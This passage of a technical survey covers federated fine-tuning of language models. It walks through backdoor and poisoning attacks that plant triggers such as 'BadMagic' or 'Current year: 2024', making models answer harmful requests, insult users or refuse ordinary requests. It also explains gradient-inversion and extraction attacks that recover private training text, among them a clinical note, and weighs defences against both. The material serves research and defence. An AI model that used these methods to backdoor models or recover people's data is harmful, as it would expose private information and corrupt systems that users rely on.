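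Dong and colleagues fine-tuned five models on general instructions, with ten participants in every round, two of whom were malicious and did not coordinate. The table compares each model with and without the attack. BLEU measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, so higher is better. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to a language model, so lower values mean more fluent writing.

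| Model | Malicious answers | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.4% → 6.6% | 0.80 → 0.71 | 14.9 → 30.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.4% → 3.7% | 0.77 → 0.83 | 21.6 → 33.7 |
| LLaMA-33B | 3.1% → 5.1% | 0.81 → 0.81 | 18.0 → 38.0 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 0.3% → 5.6% | 0.76 → 0.57 | 21.3 → 70.1 |
| GPT-2 | 0% → 0.7% | 0.69 → 0.66 | 5.9 → 5.2 |

The abstract reports a drop in BLEU of up to 14.5%, which the introduction describes as a fall from 0.83 to 0.71 on LLaMA-13B. In the results table, however, those scores belong to two different models under attack, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-7B. LLaMA-13B's score rose under attack, while ChatGLM2's fell by 25%. The abstract also reports that errors rose by more than 800%. The largest increase was in LLaMA-7B's answers about geography and engineering, where the error rate rose from 0.81% to 7.56%. That is a serious increase, but most answers were still unaffected.

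Perplexity rose by more than half in four of the five models, so the attack was also easier to notice than the abstract's claim of "surface fluency" suggests. An operator who tested the model's writing might notice a problem, although the updates passed most checks. A limit on the size of each matrix caught no malicious participants, and FoolsGold caught 1.2%. Spectral Signatures, which looks for unusual patterns of variation, caught none and wrongly flagged 13.65% of honest participants. Dong and colleagues did not report tests with Krum or the median.

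They propose that the aggregator check the product as well as the two matrices, but they did not test this. They warn that it would take away some of LoRA's efficiency, since the product is as large as the full weight matrix. The aggregator can avoid most of that cost if it only needs the product's size, because

$$\lVert BA \rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}(B^{T}B\,AA^{T})$$

and with a rank of 16, both $B^{T}B$ and $AA^{T}$ are only 16 × 16. A similar formula gives the angle between two participants' products.

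Checking only the products would miss a different attack, because the aggregator averages the matrices separately. Suppose eight honest participants send (1, 1) and two attackers send (−1, −1). Every participant's product is 1, but the averages are both 0.6, and their product is 0.36. The aggregator would have to check both the matrices and the products, or average the products instead.

### Looking for participants who are too similar

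*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same observation as FoolsGold, that attackers with a shared goal send more similar updates than honest participants do. It links two participants if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8. It then computes three numbers for each participant: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else in the graph. The aggregator groups participants by these numbers and discards those outside the majority group.

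In one round of the experiments, the four attackers were all linked to each other, while the six honest participants had no links. Those six formed the majority group because they had the same position in the graph, even though their updates were not very similar. A filter that selected the tightest cluster of updates might have kept the attackers instead.

The experiments used three models with about 7 billion parameters. Four of the ten participants were malicious. They poisoned half of their data and multiplied their updates by 1.2. The table shows the range of success rates on Llama 2 across five kinds of trigger, including "BadMagic" and "Current year: 2024".

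| Attacker's goal | Plain averaging | FLAME | FreqFed | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer harmful requests | 43–57% | 37–55% | 38–53% | 1–21% |
| Insult the user | 44–92% | 49–88% | 53–94% | 0% |
| Refuse ordinary requests | 40–91% | 39–89% | 40–90% | 0–18% |
| Misjudge the tone of film reviews | 67–74% | 73–80% | 60–75% | 37–46% |

With FedGraph, attack success rates on film reviews stayed between 29% and 50% across the three models, although according to the abstract it consistently reduces them to below 10%. Many of these apparent successes are probably ordinary mistakes, because Llama 2 also gave the attacker's answer on 34–45% of reviews without the trigger. FedGraph may therefore have removed most of the backdoor on film reviews too.

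The trigger also made little difference to how often harmful requests were answered. With plain averaging, Llama 2 answered 40–47% of them without the trigger. The attackers had apparently damaged the model's safety training in general, as in the attack by Ye and colleagues.

When attackers tried to make Llama 2 insult users, FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly discarded 2.3% of honest ones. FreqFed caught 23% of malicious updates and discarded 52% of honest updates. FreqFed did much better in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, where participants had similar data, so the unaffected majority probably formed a clear group. In the FedGraph tests, honest participants' data varied more and the attackers' updates were more alike.

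FedGraph struggles to detect a lone attacker because there are no other malicious updates for the attacker's to resemble. With one attacker among ten participants, it caught 30–40% of malicious updates. The attack was also weaker, with an average success rate of about 10% under plain averaging, although one trigger reached 37%.

It is unclear how useful the protected models were. FedGraph's perplexity was 353, compared with 255,749 for plain averaging. A model that guessed at random among the 32,000 word fragments in Llama 2's vocabulary would score 32,000, so either the undefended model was badly broken or the measurement was faulty. Differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 3$ blocked the insulting backdoors completely but made the model write nonsense.

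### Testing how an adapter behaves

Biswas and colleagues propose a defence for systems in which participants exchange LoRA matrices directly with a few neighbours instead of sending them to an aggregator. Each participant averages what it receives with its own version, so it can pass on a backdoor that it did not create. In their experiments, 16 participants each had three neighbours, and one attacker trained its model to refuse any request containing "BadMagic". The backdoor had little effect for about ten rounds, but by the end its success rate among the attacker's neighbours was 48–63%.

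The CHORUS defence tests what a neighbour's adapter (its pair of LoRA matrices) makes the model write. In the first test, the receiver shows the model an example in which an instruction containing an odd word, such as "Placid", is refused, then gives it another instruction containing that word. A backdoored model copies the refusal more readily than a clean one, even though "Placid" is not the attacker's trigger. Each receiver repeats this with 30 prompts, and the adapter fails if most of its receivers get refusals more than 25% of the time.

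The second test looks for a refusal that the model has memorised. The receiver collects phrases that the neighbour's model keeps producing, then measures how much more likely each phrase becomes when an example in the prompt contains it. The example makes an honest model much more likely to repeat the phrase, but has little effect on a backdoored model that has already learned it. For one attacker's refusal, the example raised the average log-probability per word fragment by 1.07 in the honest receivers' models but lowered it by 0.08 in the attacker's. CHORUS rejects an adapter if the change is less than a tenth of that in the receiver's own model.

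The table gives the range across two models, Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B, and two sets of instructions. AlignIns, an earlier defence, compares the directions and signs of updates. Biswas and colleagues applied it to the products of the LoRA matrices because different pairs of matrices can have the same product.

| Defence | Success among attacker's neighbours | Malicious adapters caught | Honest adapters rejected |
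|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48–63% | – | – |
| AlignIns | 0.2–23% | 75–97% | 34–37% |
| CHORUS | 0–2.2% | 100% | 0.1–4.7% |

CHORUS also detected an attacker who knew the words used in the first test and trained the model to answer them normally. By round 15, that attacker's adapter passed the first test but still failed the second. Biswas and colleagues did not test an attacker who had trained the model to pass the second test.

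CHORUS made training take 3.0 to 4.1 times as long. It checks only for refusals, so it would need different tests for backdoors that insert links or insults. An ordinary aggregator could run similar tests on each participant's matrices, unless secure aggregation hid them.

### Small models and few participants

The 2026 experiments on GAP, FedGraph, CHORUS and poisoned data from outside suppliers all used 10 or 16 participants, all of whom took part in every round. They therefore represent a group of companies or hospitals better than millions of phones. Selecting phones at random for each round would prevent an attacker who controlled only a few from making the steady series of small changes that GAP requires. Random selection would help much less against poison in a popular dataset, because many of the selected phones could hold it.

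Most of the models had between 6 and 8 billion parameters, and many dated from 2023. The newest was Qwen3-8B, from 2025, and the largest was LLaMA-33B. GAP raised LLaMA-33B's rate of malicious answers by 2 percentage points and LLaMA-7B's by 5.1 points. Dong and colleagues attribute the larger model's resistance to its spare capacity. But they also used a LoRA rank of 8 instead of 16 for the larger model, which they say weakens the attack, so the comparison does not show that larger models are safer.

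## Privacy attacks on federated language models

A language model represents text as *tokens*, the words and word fragments in its fixed vocabulary. Text is harder to reconstruct by small adjustments than a photograph, because a slightly wrong pixel hardly matters but the nearest wrong token may be an unrelated word. However, GPT-2, an early language model, has only about 50,000 tokens, so an aggregator can test each one against a participant's update.

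### Early attacks on text

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. TAG (2021) used gradient matching to search for embeddings that would produce the participant's gradient. LAMP (2022) alternated this search with rearranging the tokens, and used a language model to favour plausible sentences. FILM (2022) instead recovered the words in a batch from the gradient of the embedding layer, then assembled them into sentences. Fine-tuning usually freezes that layer, which removes the information FILM needs.

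*FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) retested these attacks on BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once, using short sentences from CoLA, a dataset about grammar. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a reconstruction shares with the original, and ROUGE-2 measures how many pairs of adjacent words it shares, both out of 100. On single sentences, TAG scored 78 for words but only 10 for pairs, so it found most of the words but put them in the wrong order. LAMP scored 84 for words and 46 for pairs. With eight sentences in a batch, TAG, LAMP and FILM all scored below 40 for words and below 6 for pairs.

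### Testing every token

DAGER, which Petrov and colleagues published in 2024, tests tokens directly. Suppose a batch contains $N$ tokens, each with an embedding of $D$ numbers, and let $Z$ be the matrix with these embeddings as its rows. The first attention layer, which lets tokens influence one another, multiplies $Z$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get $Y = ZW$. The gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = Z^{T}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial Y}$$

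so every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings in the batch. The aggregator does not know the weights, but it can check whether some combination of the columns gives a particular token's embedding. The set of all such combinations is the gradient's *column space*.

Suppose the batch contains two tokens with embeddings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the gradient has the columns (2, 1, 3) and (1, −1, 0). In both columns the third number is the sum of the first two, as it is in any combination of them. The two real tokens pass this test, while a token with the embedding (1, 1, 0) fails. With hundreds of dimensions instead of three, a token that was not in the batch is very unlikely to pass.

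The test can fail in two ways. If the batch also contained (1, 1, 0), the gradient's columns could combine to give any list of three numbers, and every token would pass. If the gradient had only the column (2, 1, 3), only multiples of that column would pass, and the aggregator would reject both real tokens. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, give the condition for a weight matrix with $r$ columns as

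$$N \le \min\{D, r\}$$

Strictly, $N$ must be less than $D$, since every token passes when the two are equal.

Many models add a position code to each embedding, so the aggregator tests each token at each position. For 16 positions in GPT-2, that is about 800,000 tests. It must then work out which tokens belong to the same sentence. In a *decoder* such as GPT-2, each position depends only on earlier ones, so the aggregator can extend a sentence one token at a time and test each extension against the next layer's gradient. In an *encoder* such as BERT, every position depends on the whole sentence, so the aggregator must test complete sentences. Ten possible tokens for each of 16 positions would give 10¹⁶ sentences to test.

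In Meerza and colleagues' tests, DAGER reconstructed batches of 16 CoLA sentences from GPT-2 with a ROUGE-1 score of 100. On BERT, it scored 99.6 with batches of one sentence but 63.6 with batches of eight.

### What LoRA hides

When participants train all the parameters, $r$ is usually in the hundreds or thousands. With LoRA, the corresponding gradient, that of the thin matrix $A$, provides only as many weighted sums as LoRA's rank. At rank 16, the test therefore works for at most 16 tokens in the entire batch, or about one short sentence. Four such sentences would need rank 64, which Sami and colleagues describe as the top of the usual range. Their tests confirmed that DAGER reconstructed 16-token texts much less well when the rank was below 16.

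LoRA also delays the attack. $B$ starts at zero, so the gradient of $A$ is zero in the first training step, and the aggregator has to wait until $B$ has changed.

### Longer texts and larger batches

*SOMP* (Li and Li, March 2026) presents a method for separating long texts in the same batch. Sixteen film reviews of 512 tokens each contain 8,192 tokens in total, twice the number of dimensions in GPT-J-6B, one of the models attacked, so a simple pass-or-fail test would accept the whole vocabulary. SOMP instead divides the attention layer's gradient among its heads, the parts of the layer that work in parallel, and ranks tokens by how well they fit across several heads. It then builds candidate sentences from the best tokens, using the model's own predictions to favour fluent ones.

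The aggregator then looks for a small set of candidates $S$ whose gradients $g_i$ add up to the gradient it received:

$$g \approx \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i g_i$$

The method picks the candidate whose gradient is closest to the right direction, subtracts that candidate's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. Omitting this step harmed the results more than omitting any other part of the method.

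The table gives ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores for film reviews on GPT-J-6B, where participants trained all the parameters.

| Reviews in batch | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 / 94.3 | 99.5 / 96.5 |
| 2 | 93.2 / 72.0 | 98.3 / 93.6 |
| 4 | 88.5 / 58.4 | 94.4 / 89.3 |
| 8 | 69.3 / 39.2 | 88.4 / 73.5 |

DAGER could reconstruct one long review almost perfectly, so the difficulty comes from mixing several. With 16 reviews, DAGER scored 31.6 and SOMP 76.4. Li and Li label these figures ROUGE-L, a measure of word order, but the other film review figures in the same table match the ROUGE-2 scores. SOMP probably improved between eight and 16 reviews because it searched more thoroughly, keeping twice as many partial sentences for the larger batch. Li and Li report that SOMP still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128, on both GPT-J-6B and the newer Qwen3-8B.

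The attack needs little computing power. On GPT-2, reconstructing 16 reviews took between 11 and 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card, depending on how thorough the search was.

FedSpy-LLM, which Meerza and colleagues published in April 2026, returns to gradient matching but adds a penalty for embeddings outside the column space. It then orders the recovered tokens by choosing, for each position, the token that brings the partial sentence's gradient closest in direction to the real one. This avoids testing complete sentences, so it helps most with encoders. With 16 CoLA sentences on BERT, FedSpy-LLM scored 66.6 on ROUGE-1, compared with 40.9 for DAGER.

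On decoders, DAGER sometimes outperforms FedSpy-LLM at larger batch sizes, although Meerza and colleagues say that FedSpy-LLM, their attack, does better on larger batches. On GPT-2, DAGER scored higher with 32 CoLA sentences (91.2 against 63.6) and with 64 (86.3 against 47.7). FedSpy-LLM was ahead with 128, but scored only 33.3.

Larger models leaked more. With 64 sentences, FedSpy-LLM scored 52.3 on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 69.1 on the 70-billion-parameter version. This fits the condition above, because larger models have longer embeddings, which can keep more tokens distinct.

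Meerza and colleagues also attacked clinical notes, which are longer and full of unusual terms. With BERT and a batch of four notes, the reconstructions had a ROUGE-1 score of 66.2. One reconstruction revealed that a newborn boy had entered intensive care and included most of the reason for his admission.

### Noise, rounding and local training

An exact test is sensitive to small changes in the gradient. If noise changes the column (2, 1, 3) to (2, 1, 3.01), the real tokens no longer fit exactly. The aggregator can allow near misses, but a large tolerance also accepts wrong tokens.

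Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, replaced the test with a distance that the attacker can reduce gradually. If $P$ projects a vector onto the column space, the distance for an embedding $v$ is

$$\lVert v - Pv \rVert$$

The attacker starts with random embeddings and adjusts them to reduce this distance in several layers. A sentence that only repeated one correct token would also have a distance of zero, so for encoders TIGER requires the recovered embeddings together to account for the whole gradient.

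Kalikman and colleagues tested two recent Google models, the decoder Gemma-3-4B-IT and the encoder EmbeddingGemma-300M, on passages from Wikipedia. On the decoder, TIGER kept a ROUGE-1 score above 70 with noise of up to 0.001, while DAGER's score fell almost to zero. On the encoder, TIGER scored 60 with batches of 16 passages. They report that TIGER also performs well when participants round their gradients to save bandwidth.

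SOMP was more sensitive to noise. With a single film review on GPT-2, its ROUGE-1 score fell from 78.1 with noise of 0.00001 to 26.7 with 0.0001 and 9.6 with 0.0005. These noise levels are not directly comparable with TIGER's, because gradients differ in size between models.

Meerza and colleagues combined noise with clipping, and FedSpy-LLM still scored 59.1 on batches of four film reviews, down from 77.2. They call the combination differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Their $\varepsilon$ is the clipping limit, not the usual measure of privacy loss, for which 0.3 would normally mean strong protection. The noise was 0.00001, 30,000 times smaller than the clipping limit and far too little for a meaningful privacy guarantee. They did not go beyond these settings because stronger ones greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

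Li and Li also tested SOMP on federated averaging. On GPT-2, SOMP's ROUGE-1 score was 99.1 after two passes over the participant's data and 95.7 after 20, whereas attacks on images failed within six steps in Du and colleagues' tests. However, Li and Li's learning rate was only 0.0001, as in the test of VGIA, so the model may have changed very little. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the score after ten passes was 99.8. Li and Li also do not say how much data the participant had.

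### Wide adapters

*Adapters* are small trainable modules placed between a model's frozen layers. Each compresses its input through a narrow bottleneck layer, then expands it. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attacks federations that share only these modules.

In the UTR attack, the aggregator divides each bottleneck neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient, which gives a mixture of the tokens that activated the neuron. It tests the whole vocabulary against these mixtures to find the words in the batch. It then builds sentences from those words, discards ungrammatical ones, and tests the rest against an adapter deeper in the model.

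UTR can recover at most as many distinct tokens as the bottleneck has neurons. In the main tests, the bottleneck was half as wide as the model, giving about 640 neurons in GPT-2 Large and 1,792 in Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen, UTR scored 100 for both words and word pairs on three datasets, with up to 128 sentences in a batch. On GPT-2 Large, it was just as successful with CoLA's short sentences, but on two sets of film reviews its score fell from 100 with 32 reviews in a batch to zero with 64.

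Chen and colleagues suggest that the attack failed on GPT-2 because each position depends only on earlier ones. Qwen works the same way and the attack did not fail on it, so GPT-2's narrower bottleneck is a more likely explanation. Their own tests support this, because the attack was less successful with narrower bottlenecks.

UTR also needs an adapter directly after the embedding layer, where tokens have not yet influenced one another. Only some adapter systems include one. The attack does not apply directly to LoRA.

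Zeroing 90% of the gradient reduced UTR's success to about 65%, and zeroing 99% reduced it to about 25%. Strong noise stopped the attack but made the model unusable. The paper's text and results table give different figures for how much noise was needed. In these tests, the server added the noise after combining the updates, which would not protect participants from the server.

### A tampered pretrained model

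A malicious aggregator can get around LoRA's limit by changing the frozen model as well as the LoRA matrices. The crafted models described earlier relied on an activation function that switches neurons off, but LoRA's matrices usually have no such function after them.

MineGrad, the attack by Sami and colleagues, makes each column of $B$ reveal one token instead. The altered model adds a strong marker to each position in the text and passes the embeddings through its layers almost unchanged. The aggregator sets $A$ so that each column of $B$ responds to a different marker. Each column's gradient still mixes all the tokens, but the token with the matching marker so far outweighs the rest that the gradient is nearly a copy of it.

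At rank 4, one layer reveals four tokens, so four layers reveal a 16-token text. Adding layers can therefore make up for a low rank. In one test, rank 2 with several layers gave the same scores as rank 16 with one layer.

Sami and colleagues tested MineGrad on 16-token texts from five datasets, using rank 4. On BERT-base and two versions of RoBERTa, a related model, the average BLEU score was between 0.98 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. On BERT-large, it was between 0.73 and 0.82. In larger batches, each gradient reveals an average of the tokens at the same position in different texts, and the aggregator searches the vocabulary for tokens that fit. The attack recovered 98–100% of the tokens from batches of eight texts and 42–52% from batches of 64.

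The same method works on image models that divide a picture into patches, but less precisely. The average LPIPS on small photographs was about 0.2, above the maximum of 0.1 that Du and colleagues set for a successful reconstruction.

The tampered model is useless for its intended task, and Sami and colleagues did not try to hide this. They argue that the attack needs only one round and that phones often train overnight with nobody watching. A participant could still detect the tampering by comparing the model with a public copy of BERT. If the aggregator had trained the original model itself, there might be no public copy.

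### Text that the model memorises

An attacker may not need an update if the model has memorised its training text. In an *extraction* attack, the attacker prompts the model and looks for training text in its answers. Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2 this way in 2021. In a federation, the aggregator and every participant can try this, even with secure aggregation, because they all have the global model.

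Participants can also exploit the finite vocabulary. Suppose a participant knows that another company's messages contain the phrase "the door code is" followed by four digits. It can calculate the probability that the global model gives to each of the 10,000 possible codes. If the model gives one code a far higher probability than the others, it has probably memorised that code.

Membership inference works much as it does for classifiers, except that the attacker averages the loss over all the tokens in a text. An aggregator that sees individual updates can test which participant's data included the text, while a participant usually cannot. A malicious aggregator can also tamper with the pretrained model before participants train it. Sami and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Liu and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, that describe such tampering for membership inference or extraction,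 including when participants train only a few parameters.

The reconstruction scores above do not measure these risks. LoRA may reduce memorisation because it trains fewer parameters, but a short secret takes up little space. A random 16-digit number contains about 53 bits, while the pair of LoRA matrices in the first section has about 98,000 parameters.

### Whether sharing fewer parameters protects privacy

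Sharing fewer parameters makes reconstruction harder for an honest-but-curious aggregator. Meerza and colleagues attacked batches of four CoLA sentences from participants who trained the whole model, used SLoRA (a version of LoRA for federated learning), or used FedAdapter, which trains adapters. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

| Model | Attack | Whole model | SLoRA | FedAdapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
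| BERT-base | DAGER | 90.3 | 61.2 | 39.1 |
| BERT-base | FedSpy-LLM | 91.6 | 72.5 | 49.6 |
| GPT-2 | DAGER | 100 | 58.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-2 | FedSpy-LLM | 94.3 | 61.9 | 45.7 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | DAGER | 100 | 48.7 | 38.1 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | FedSpy-LLM | 96.6 | 55.7 | 41.1 |

The loss of word order was greater. On Llama 2, FedSpy-LLM's ROUGE-2 score fell from 93.1 to 36.3 with SLoRA. For these methods, FedSpy-LLM adds a further penalty that pushes embeddings towards the column space, but its benefit is limited because the real embeddings also lie partly outside that space when a batch has more tokens than the rank.

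These reconstructions could still expose a name or a diagnosis, so LoRA by itself can't be relied on to protect privacy. The risk depends less on the number of trainable parameters than on how many tokens can be distinguished in the shared gradients, which is why UTR succeeded against wide adapters even though most of the model was frozen. An operator could choose a low rank to limit how many tokens can be distinguished, but MineGrad shows that a malicious aggregator can overcome this limit by combining several layers.

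The protection also depends on how much text a participant trains on. At rank 16, a hospital training on long clinical notes exceeds DAGER's limit many times over in every batch, but a phone training on a single ten-word message may not exceed it.

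## Which attacks each protection stops

A federation needs protection from both its aggregator and its participants, and a measure that protects against one often does nothing against the other. The table shows how seven protections affect the main attacks. DP stands for differential privacy, and a dash means the protection has no effect on the attack.

| Attack | Secure aggregation | Robust aggregation | Record-level DP | Participant-level DP | Validity proofs | Trusted hardware | Consistency checks |
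|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant sends an enormous update | – | Stopped | – | Stopped | Stopped | – | – |
| Participant sends small harmful updates over many rounds | – | Weakened | – | Weakened | Weakened | – | – |
| Supplier poisons honest participants' data | – | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | – | – | – |
| Participant infers membership from the global model | – | – | Weakened | Weakened | – | – | – |
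| Participant imitates another's data with a GAN | – | – | – | Weakened | – | – | – |
| Aggregator reads individual updates | Stopped | – | Weakened | – | – | Stopped | – |
| Aggregator sends everyone a crafted model | Weakened | – | Weakened | – | – | Weakened | Weakened |
| Aggregator sends participants different models | – | – | Weakened | – | – | Stopped | Stopped |
| Aggregator plants a backdoor | – | – | – | – | – | Weakened | Weakened |

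In the record-level column, each participant adds noise while it trains. In the participant-level column, the aggregator clips the updates and adds the noise. Validity proofs are cryptographic proofs that an update obeys a rule, such as a size limit. Trusted hardware runs the aggregation program where the aggregator's operator cannot read or change it. Consistency checks let participants confirm that they all received the same model and that the aggregator added up their updates correctly. Trusted hardware and consistency checks weaken some attacks without stopping them, because the operator can still supply a bad starting model.

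"Stopped" holds only within each protection's limits. Robust aggregation, for instance, fails if attackers outnumber honest participants.

### Why secure and robust aggregation conflict

*Achieving security and privacy in federated learning systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2021) explains why secure aggregation and robust aggregation conflict. In the earlier example, nine participants sent 1.0 and the tenth sent −20, and the median was still 1.0. With secure aggregation, the aggregator sees only the sum, −11. It cannot tell whether one participant sent −20 or all ten sent −1.1, so it cannot take a median or exclude anyone. If it notices that the model has got worse, it can only discard the whole round, including the nine honest updates.

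Having participants add the noise avoids this conflict, because the aggregator still receives individual updates. But Blanco-Justicia and colleagues conclude that it reduces accuracy too much. A participant that trains on the same data in every round uses up some of its privacy budget each time. If the budgets for each round are simply added together, a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 over 100 rounds allows only 0.01 per round, which takes 100 times as much noise as a single round with an $\varepsilon$ of 1. More careful accounting reduces this noise considerably. The distributed version of differential privacy also needs far less noise per participant, but it brings the conflict back because it relies on secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the aggregator.

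Blanco-Justicia and colleagues propose hiding who sent an update instead of what it contains. A participant passes its update to another participant, who either submits it or passes it on again. The aggregator can still run Krum or the median, but cannot tell where any update came from. They argue that this protects privacy well enough when the data contain no identifying details such as names or pictures. That condition excludes much of what people keep on their phones, because gradient inversion can recover a face or a licence plate as easily from an anonymous update as from one whose sender is known. Forwarding also exposes updates to other participants unless the sender encrypts them for the aggregator.

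Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also list secure aggregation and anonymous channels as countermeasures to the GAN attack by Hitaj and colleagues, although that attack needs only the global model.

### Proving that an update is within limits

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A participant can use one to show that its update is no larger than a set limit, so the aggregator can enforce clipping without seeing the update.

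In the *RoFL* system (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021), each participant sends a *commitment* to every number in its update, which fixes the number without revealing it. The aggregator can add the commitments together, so it still gets the sum. The participant then proves either that each number lies within a range or that the sum of the numbers' squares is below a limit.

The second proof is not enough on its own because the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as in secure aggregation. If that number were 100, a parameter of 10 would have a square of 0 and would seem harmless. RoFL therefore also requires a proof that every parameter is small. The real system wraps around at a number too large for the squares of small parameters to reach.

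The aggregator can limit the size of each update to 1.5 times the median size that participants report. It does not have to verify the reports, because a minority of false ones cannot move the median far.

Lycklama and colleagues tested a size limit against backdoors on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. It stopped model replacement in a single round, even when attackers adapted to the limit. It also stopped one attacker who took part in every round from targeting common inputs, such as ordinary 7s, but not rare ones, such as 7s written in the European style. The rare-input backdoor reached a 50% success rate after 75 rounds on the digits, and a similar one took 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. Adding a pixel pattern to common images made them behave like rare ones, so an attacker who can alter the input can easily get around the limit.

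Lycklama and colleagues consider this acceptable in large federations, where few attackers could take part in so many rounds. But the phones in such federations are the devices least able to handle the computation. For 262,000 parameters, making the proof took 157 seconds on a machine with 16 virtual processors and 514 seconds on one with two. The aggregator needed about 20 seconds to check each participant's proof.

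*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows a wider choice of checks. The aggregator can use any test of a single update that depends only on public information, such as whether the update points in roughly the same direction as one computed on clean data. Each participant splits its update, and a proof that it passes the test, into shares and distributes them to the other participants, who check the proof together. The aggregator uses an error-correcting code to recover the right result even if some participants lie. This works for up to 32 attackers among 100 participants.

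A third system, ACORN, comes from researchers at Google and Amazon. The table compares the published costs, although the systems ran on different machines.

| System | Numbers in the update | Time | Data per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL, limit on total size | 262,000 | 157 seconds to make the proof | 75 MB |
| EIFFeL, 100 participants | 1,000 | 2.4 seconds for the whole round | 13.3 MB |
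| EIFFeL, 100 participants | 10,000 | 20.5 seconds for the whole round | 132 MB |
| ACORN | 250,000 | under 80 seconds of computation | – |

RoFL's 75 MB is 72 times the size of the unprotected update. EIFFeL is more flexible but uses even more data, about 13 kilobytes for each number in the update, compared with about 0.3 for RoFL. To reduce the overhead, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compressed a CIFAR-10 network's 273,000 parameters into 10,000 numbers, which lowered accuracy by about 7%. The time EIFFeL takes also grows faster than the number of participants, from 2.4 seconds with 100 to 10.4 seconds with 250.

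These are small models by current standards. RoFL's running time and upload size grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so a LoRA adapter with 4 million parameters would take about 40 minutes per round on the faster machine and require an upload of more than a gigabyte.

RoFL can use spot checks, which cut the time to make a proof from 154 seconds to nine. The aggregator waits until a participant has committed to its update, then asks for proofs that a random selection of its parameters are within the limit. If at least 0.5% of the parameters exceed the limit and the aggregator checks about 3,700, the chance of missing them all is less than one in 100 million, however large the model is. Spot checks work only with a limit on each parameter, because with a limit on the total size a single unchecked value could exploit the wraparound.

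An invalid update can also disrupt training. According to Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, RoFL must abandon the round when it finds one, so an attacker could stall the federation by sending one every round. Lycklama and colleagues say that RoFL's aggregator discards the update and flags the sender, and abandons the round only if the masks fail to cancel. EIFFeL removes invalid updates and continues. *Armadillo* describes a system that also guarantees that the aggregator gets the sum of the valid updates. It needs a fixed number of message exchanges, whereas in the robust version of ACORN (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) the number grows with the number of participants.

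None of these systems can run Krum or the median, which compare participants' updates with one another. An earlier system, BREA, runs Multi-Krum on hidden updates, but it reveals the distance between every pair of updates and took 18.5 times as long as EIFFeL with 250 participants. A proof also can't show that an update is honest, because a participant who trains normally on mislabelled data can produce a valid proof.

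These proofs protect the aggregator from participants. *EIFL* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, protecting the global model's privacy and integrity from an untrusted server.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner cannot read, and can sign a statement identifying the program. Participants check this statement before they encrypt their updates for the program. The program can then decrypt the updates, run Krum or any other rule on them, add noise and release only the result. This resolves the conflict more completely than validity proofs do, because the program can compare updates while the operator sees none of them. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), by Google researchers, proposes such a design, with open-source code so that outsiders can check what the server runs.

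Participants must then trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from this hardware by observing side effects such as timing and memory access. The signed statement shows only which program is running, so someone still has to read its code to confirm it does nothing harmful.

Splitting each update between two servers that promise not to share what they receive also keeps any one operator from seeing it. This makes checking updates much more efficient, but people in the industry told Lycklama and colleagues that organisations have struggled to set it up, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers.

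### Voting among separately trained models

An operator can also limit the damage from poisoning without identifying the attackers. In FLCert, published in 2022, the aggregator randomly divides participants into groups, trains a separate model for each group and combines the models' outputs for each input by a vote. Each attacker can therefore corrupt only its own group's vote.

Suppose 20 models classify an image, with 15 voting for the correct class, two for the runner-up and three for other classes. Six attackers in six different groups could switch six votes from the correct class to the runner-up, making it 9 to 8, and the answer would still be right. A seventh would change it. In general, if the correct class leads by a margin of $\Delta$ votes after allowing for ties, the answer is safe from $m$ attackers when

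$$\Delta \ge 2m$$

The share of test images that meet this condition is the *certified accuracy*. It is a lower bound that holds whatever the attackers do within their groups, whereas most results for robust aggregation cover only the attacks researchers tried.

*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) improves on random grouping when participants have very different data. In its simulation, each of 100 participants had examples of only two of the ten digits. A random group might contain nobody with a 7, and its model would then vote wrongly on every 7. CARVY-FL has each participant train briefly and uses the resulting updates to estimate which participants have similar data. It then spreads similar participants across different groups, which in the simulation produced 20 groups of five.

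With 50 training images per participant, CARVY-FL kept certified accuracy on handwritten digits above 80% with up to five attackers, while random grouping did so with up to two. Without attackers, both methods were about 90% accurate. A single shared model's certified accuracy was almost zero with one attacker. In tests with real backdoor attacks, CARVY-FL was clearly better than random grouping with eight attackers but sometimes worse with ten or eleven, because the tests put each attacker in a different group, which gave the attackers half the votes.

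CARVY-FL's certificate is less secure than FLCert's. The calculation assumes that an attacker affects only its own group, but a false update in the first step could change the estimate of which participants resemble each other, and therefore which groups honest participants train in. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can influence their own placement but do not extend the certificate to cover this.

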